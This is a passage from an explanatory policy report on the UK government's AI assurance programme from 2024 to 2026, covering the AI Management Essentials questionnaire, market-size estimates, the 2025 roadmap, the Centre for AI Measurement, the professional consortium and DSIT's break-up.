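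The guide divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating. An organisation first gathers evidence on how a system performs and how its makers designed it. It then assesses the risks and compares the evidence with benchmarks from standards or regulators. Finally, it puts the findings into a form others can use, such as a report, a dashboard or, eventually, a certificate.

Most of the techniques in the guide also appear in the 2021 roadmap. The guide adds risk assessment, in which an organisation looks for what could go wrong, including damage to its own reputation. The techniques can apply to the training data, the model, the finished system, or the setting in which people use it. DSIT advised combining several techniques and using more where the risk was higher.

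In one of the guide's invented examples, a growing company has built an AI system to sift job applicants. It brings in an outside auditor, who agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access, and measures the outcomes. The auditor finds that the system favours people from a certain area, which may be a hidden form of bias because addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor recommends changes and then helps the developers make them. That help is sensible, but the same auditor could not then judge the corrected system with full independence.

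The guide states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". It matches existing standards to a bias audit and sorts them much as the 2021 roadmap did. It also raises the question of how good the result must be ("Is some bias acceptable?"), but refers readers to two international documents without suggesting an answer.

The guide also says that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) cannot accredit firms that sell "assurance as a service", because UKAS might also have to review the services of those firms' clients, which would be a conflict of interest. A company that hires a consultancy to check its AI therefore cannot use accreditation to tell a good consultancy from a bad one. The 2021 roadmap had not dwelt on this limit.

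The guide ends with five actions for organisations:

- check which existing laws apply, such as data protection and equality law
- train staff in AI assurance
- review internal governance and risk management
- look out for new guidance from regulators
- take part in developing standards

All of this is reasonable for beginners, but it is odd that none of the five is to commission an independent check, since the programme was trying to create a market for such checks. DSIT intended the guide as the first of a series. The RTA followed it with advice on buying and using AI in hiring, which it announced in *How AI assurance can support trustworthy AI in recruitment*.

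### AI Management Essentials

The RTA's next product was a questionnaire called AI Management Essentials (AIME). On 6 November, Peter Kyle, who had become technology secretary after Labour won the July 2024 election, announced a consultation on it, as techUK's *DSIT Secretary of State Announces RTA AI Assurance Initiative* (2024) reports. He launched the consultation alongside a study of the UK assurance market.

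AIME was a self-assessment tool for any organisation that develops or uses AI, but mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) explains that such firms struggled to navigate the many existing frameworks. DSIT drew the tool's questions from three of them: ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and the EU AI Act. It then tested a prototype in three pilots with industry and three workshops.

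DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), the draft itself, has ten sections of multiple-choice questions:

| Theme | Sections |
|---|---|
| Internal processes | Record of AI systems; AI policy; fairness |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment; risk assessment; data management; bias mitigation; data protection |
| Communication | Issue reporting; communication with third parties |

DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended improvements. The consultation covered only the questions.

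Suppose a firm with thirty employees pays for an online CV-screening tool and fills in AI Management Essentials. In the first section, the firm says whether it keeps a record of its AI systems and, if so, whether it obtains documents from suppliers. In the second, it says whether it has a policy that makes clear who is responsible for AI. In the third, the screening tool counts as having a direct impact on individuals because it helps to make decisions about them, so the firm has to say whether it has defined fairness and can detect unfair outcomes. The firm must then consider effects on applicants' "life opportunities" and say whether it checks that the screening tool is working as expected. It can skip most of the data management questions because it does not train any AI itself.

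The section on bias is difficult for a firm that buys its AI tool. The firm has to say whether it has records of the full extent of the data used to train the tool, which a small customer is unlikely to get from its supplier. If it answers "Not for any", it is told to skip the next question, on due diligence, which suggests asking the supplier for the results of a bias audit. The firms that know least about their tools therefore miss the most useful suggestion. The recommendations might have filled this gap, but DSIT never published them.

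The remaining sections would prompt the firm to assess data protection risks, give applicants a way to report problems, and decide what information to provide about the tool. By the end, the firm would have a reasonable idea of the gaps in its management, but it would not know whether the tool treats applicants fairly, because AIME covers an organisation's processes, not its AI products. A firm could give the best answer to every question and still be using a model like the ones Coefficient tested. Nobody outside the firm would check its answers, and DSIT said that completing the form brought no certification and did not prove compliance with the frameworks it was based on.

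### The consultation and the decision to drop AIME

The consultation on *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* closed on 29 January 2025 with 65 responses. In its reply, dated 6 February 2026, DSIT reported that the vast majority of respondents thought AIME was valuable. Their main complaints were the technical language and the single set of questions for every kind of organisation. Respondents also pointed out that buyers of AI often cannot see a supplier's training data or internal processes. Many wanted separate routes through the tool, depending on an organisation's size and role.

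The most consequential proposal was to make companies complete AIME before they could sell AI to the government. An overwhelming majority agreed that this would be a strong incentive to manage AI well. Most also thought it could harm competition, because large suppliers would find the form easier to complete than small ones. Some said the answers would need auditing. The Local Government Association's *DSIT Consultation* objected to the yes/no format and suggested exploring a certificate for suppliers that completed AIME, with a central list of holders. Without an audit, the certificate would have relied on suppliers' own unchecked answers.

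DSIT decided not to publish AIME, and therefore not to require it in procurement. It accepted that the scope had been too broad and planned simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. No final version of AIME had appeared by December 2026. The feedback does not fully explain the decision, since most respondents wanted DSIT to improve the tool and many had suggested how. By dropping it, DSIT also gave up a way for a voluntary programme to create demand through government spending without a new law.

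### The end of the RTA

The RTA did not last as long as its own consultation. On 22 January 2025, a week before the deadline for responses, it announced in Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that DSIT had split its work and staff between three teams:

- The AI Opportunities Unit took over AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, a government competition for AI projects.
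- The expanded Government Digital Service (GDS) took over responsible use of AI and data in the public sector, algorithmic transparency, and privacy-enhancing technologies.
- The Digital Inclusion team took over research on public attitudes.

The stated aim was to put specialists close to the people driving AI adoption. This meant that the assurance team joined a unit whose purpose was to promote AI. The move may have made it easier to reach companies about to buy a system, but it left the team further from the independent body ministers had promised in 2018.

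The public record does not show exactly when Burch's leadership ended. She was still executive director on 9 October 2024, the date of WIG's *Breakfast Briefing with Felicity Burch, Executive Director, Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024). The position ceased to exist when the unit did.

The RTA's final post also promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel at GDS. GDS's *DSIT seeks AI experts for new Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) invited applications that July. The panel first met on 2 March 2026, more than a year after the RTA's post and almost two and a half years after the CDEI's board had ended. Its chair is Jeni Tennison, executive director of the campaign group Connected by Data. Members are unpaid and, under the panel's terms of reference, are asked for only one or two hours a month. The terms list Emily Middleton, a director general, as the senior official sponsor.

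The panel advises on AI in public services, so it did not replace the CDEI's board as a source of outside advice on the assurance market. It has worked with teams developing an AI voice service for government and AI tutors for schools. In a post that June, Tennison (2026) called the panel a pilot and wrote that it "is not a governance body" and cannot provide assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. The panel plans to publish an independent report at the end of its first term.

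## 2025 and 2026: a market, a profession and the end of DSIT

In November 2024, two months before the RTA closed, DSIT published its first estimate of the size of the UK's AI assurance market. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in). Ministers and trade bodies still repeat these figures, usually beside a later forecast that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035.

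### What the figures count

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. The others were 225 AI developers, 182 firms with several lines of business, and 33 companies that used AI and did assurance in-house. Frontier Economics left out universities and charities because they do not sell services commercially. DSIT put the details of the counting method in a separate annex.

The specialists contributed £0.36 billion, so nearly two thirds of the total came from firms whose main business was not AI assurance. Developers were the largest group of suppliers, and a developer that tests its own product is not independent. The market for third-party assurance was therefore well under £1 billion, though DSIT gave no separate figure for it.

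The £18.8 billion forecast appeared in September 2025, in the foreword to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), not in the 2024 report. It assumed that the UK would remove barriers to the widespread adoption of AI, but DSIT did not show how it calculated the figure. The foreword put the potential at "over" £18.8 billion, while a ministerial statement the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), put it at "as much as" that amount. Frontier Economics projected a smaller market of £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming that growth continued at about the rate of the previous five years. Its *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* adds that this could happen "even if many of the current market barriers persist".

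The market would have to grow about 18% a year to go from £1.01 billion to £6.53 billion in eleven years, and about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion. Companies buy assurance for AI they use or plan to use, so the higher forecast depends heavily on how fast they adopt AI, which the assurance programme can influence only a little. Analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had earlier estimated, in a paper published by the Social Market Foundation, that assurance could be worth over £18 billion a year to the UK by 2030. It is unclear whether that estimate and the £18.8 billion forecast are related.

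The 2024 research gave better evidence about buyers. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessment, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI complied with UK regulations. Researchers also held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who said they would not trust assurance from a profit-making developer alone. Most did not want to study the evidence themselves and looked for simple signals such as a familiar brand or a kitemark. DSIT took this as a reason to support independent assessors and promised to produce a plan by the end of 2024.

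### The 2025 roadmap

The plan came out on 3 September 2025, eight months late. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced it, as National Technology News' *UK government launches AI assurance roadmap* reports, and Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, wrote the foreword. DSIT credited no official as its author. It identified four obstacles to a trusted market and promised an action on each:

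| Obstacle | What DSIT found | What DSIT promised |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Customers could not tell how good services were, and no certificate for assurance skills came from an accredited body | A consortium to develop an assurance profession |
| Skills | Firms struggled to find people who combined machine learning, law and governance | A framework of skills and competencies |
| Access to information | Clients were reluctant to show assessors their data, models and documents | A map of what assessors need, and a look at how government could help them get it |
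| Innovation | Investors had little incentive to fund new methods of testing | An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund |

On quality, DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum study that found 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could cause harm. On skills, the Alan Turing Institute studied AI auditors at DSIT's request and found that they must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Most firms trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use.

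Access to information is the most awkward of the four. An assessor may need anything from a client's policy documents to "white box" access to the inner workings of its model. The check is worthless if the client withholds too much, but disclosure may expose trade secrets or personal data. DSIT pointed to a pilot in which the AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined created secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model without either side revealing everything to the other. It also suggested standards and government-backed guidelines on what clients should share, though neither these nor the enclaves would oblige a client to share anything.

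### Why DSIT started with people

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. An auditor who tests recruitment software for bias could hold a professional certificate or join a register, the auditor's method could carry a quality mark, or the auditor's employer could gain accreditation. DSIT excluded certifying the software itself as beyond the scope of its work. The focus groups had wanted a mark they could recognise, but none of the three options would put one on an AI product.

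DSIT thought that certifying people had the most potential in the near term. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals had developed certificates in a related field. DSIT could also follow the model of the UK Cyber Security Council, which publishes a standard that employers can use to judge a practitioner's competence.

The other two options depended more directly on technical standards, which were few, new or not widely used. Certifying a method can also be slow and expensive. DSIT cited a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Assurance firms also often combine methods differently for each client. A certificate for one method could go out of date, or suggest that experts agreed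 on the method when they did not. DSIT doubted that one set of requirements for accrediting firms could fit them all, because their services varied so much. The accreditation body UKAS was running a pilot, but only for bodies that certify companies' AI management against ISO/IEC 42001.

In 2021 the CDEI had preferred to begin with single certification schemes. DSIT's change of mind was reasonable given how slowly firms had taken up the standards. But a certificate shows only that an auditor is competent, and does not remove the auditor's incentive to be lenient with a paying client. A code of ethics might help if a professional body could expel members who broke it and buyers cared about membership. DSIT thought it premature to set up a regulated body, so the profession would start without that kind of enforcement.

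### The Innovation Fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

DSIT planned to open the first round of the Innovation Fund in spring 2026. The money was for new ways to check highly capable AI systems, with a focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry last updated on 28 July, lists the kinds of work the fund would support (research, pilots and prototypes) but no awards. techUK's *One year on* (2026) proposed that an event on 28 September discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". Outside firms were apparently still waiting to apply a year after the announcement.

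On 29 January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national institute for measurement science. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT for four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative to NPL.

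The wording of the announcements suggests that the £10.5 million came out of the £11 million fund, but published accounts do not settle the question. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* reports that the centre's creation "forms part of" it. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, used similar words. The contract notice does not mention the fund. If the money did come from the fund, only £500,000 was left for everyone else, unless NPL passes some of its share on; if it did not, the government has committed £21.5 million in all.

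The centre's subject is a weakness in AI testing. Suppose an auditor reports that recruitment software scores one ethnic group three points lower than another. An employer needs to know whether the gap would be the same with different CVs, at another laboratory, or for the employer's own vacancies. Metrologists deal with such questions by defining exactly what they are measuring and stating how uncertain the result is, and auditors who did the same could compare their findings.

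The contract's performance targets are modest for the price. They include at least three research outputs and three events or outside engagements a year, and three joint research projects or industry events in total. None measures whether assurance firms adopt the centre's methods.

The centre's head is Stacie Hoffmann, who was previously head of digital standards at DSIT, where she oversaw the AI Standards Hub. In early September 2026 the centre opened a call for evidence, which closed on 9 October. The centre asked assurance firms, developers, buyers, researchers, regulators and standards bodies what they could not yet test, what stood in the way, and where public support would help. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) says the answers would help decide which testing problems the centre takes on first. NPL scheduled the centre's official launch for 10 November.

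### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

The consortium DSIT had promised began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, announced it. BCS leads the consortium, and the technologist Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. In Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, McGuigan calls assurance "essential infrastructure" for an economy that wants to adopt AI at scale and promises "practical steps" to show organisations what good assurance looks like.

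BCS lists its own group chief executive, Sharon Gunn, as vice-chair. The other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts: Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, and Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at Southampton. There are also observers, whom BCS does not name, and an industry advisory group under techUK.

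The consortium has five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | What it covers | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | What an assurance professional needs to know, and routes in from fields such as cyber security and internal audit | A skills and competencies framework |
| Code of ethics and registration | Standards of behaviour, independence and accountability | A voluntary code and a registration process |
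| Information access | What assessors need to see for different kinds of check, and what stops them | A statement of information requirements |
| Data standards and international interoperability | How UK practice fits with the EU, the US and others | Recommendations on adopting standards and on making UK skills and professional standards work abroad |
| Building the profession | Certification or registration, in-house or third-party work, and growth | A vision paper with recommendations |

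This matches the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of professionalisation, which usually includes training or certification and may also include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. The next step is likely to be a certification scheme. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* (2026) describes the first-year work as building blocks for such a scheme, and techUK has since suggested that it start with AI auditors.

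In September 2026 techUK reported that the code, the skills framework and the information map were under way. The first year runs to June 2027, so the consortium is not late.

Its membership suits the task, since any later system of accreditation and standards would have to involve UKAS and BSI. But BCS had campaigned for a register before it took charge of designing one, and it could gain if it ended up running it. The founding members also include no regulator. Companies told the CDEI in 2022 that complying with the law was a key reason to buy assurance, so recognition by regulators would make a code more valuable to an auditor's clients.

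### The break-up of DSIT

Six weeks after the consortium's launch, its sponsor ceased to exist. On 22 July 2026 the prime minister divided DSIT's work between other departments. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official fact sheet, sets out the main transfers:

- The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute. A new AI taskforce at the centre of government would drive the overall strategy.
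- The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), with the job of connecting science and technology to business.
- DCMS took over the Government Digital Service, telecoms and online safety.

The Cabinet Office argued that technology and innovation are not a separate sector of the economy and belong in the departments where they can have the most direct effect. But the move separated DSIT's AI assurance team from the AI Security Institute. In November 2024, when both were in DSIT, the department had promised that they would develop new methods together.

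The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for the measurement centre's launch event, gives the best clue to where it went. It lists the government's keynote speaker as Catherine Page, a deputy director at DBIST who leads policy on AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the AI sector. DSIT had placed its assurance team in a unit with much the same purpose, so assurance most likely moved to DBIST. However, Page's biography does not say that she is responsible for assurance, and neither document names the official who is. The launch programme lists Narayan as Minister for AI without giving a department.

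Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, the programme's best-known official, has left government. After running the assurance work, she led DSIT teams on AI adoption and skills, then on AI for local growth. By November 2026 she was director of AI assurance at Frontier Economics, the consultancy that had measured the AI assurance market for DSIT two years earlier. Her NPL biography does not give dates for these moves.

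The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists a letter about the reorganisation, dated 8 September, from the three cabinet ministers whose departments absorbed DSIT's work. A week later the committee took evidence on it from six witnesses, including Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government and Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society.

### A role for the AI Security Institute

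In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) should become the assurance market's new public anchor. The government founded the institute in 2023 to test the most advanced AI models, but it has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026, they write, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it needs a role that depends less on goodwill.

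They suggest it could support the market by developing Inspect, its free software for testing AI models, into a standard tool, so that new assurance firms would not have to build their own. They also suggest it could define the checks the government should require when buying AI for critical infrastructure, and UKAS could then certify firms able to carry them out. Requiring these checks would create the kind of demand that DSIT gave up when it dropped AI Management Essentials.

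Cavanaugh and Camilleri admit that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit and that its technical staff could become overstretched, but they think no other public body is better placed. Their case is strongest for advanced models, where few people have the institute's expertise, and weaker for the rest of the market. In 2025 DSIT noted that the institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, and a bank or employer worried about discrimination needs a different kind of check. NPL already has a contract to help industry develop and validate assurance tools. The part about UKAS also needs more work, because DSIT's 2024 guide said that UKAS could not accredit firms selling "assurance as a service" without a conflict of interest.

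Cavanaugh and Camilleri also overstate how much of the market has grown up around the institute. They credit its network with creating 12,500 jobs, but that figure comes from the 2024 count of all types of supplier, when the institute was a year old. They say the government forecast a market of nearly £20 billion by 2030, but the forecast was for 2035.

Their starting point is sound, because developers can refuse access to private assessors just as they can to the institute. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed both access and verification on 18 November. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety, including the independent verification of safety claims and the lack of statutory powers to access models.
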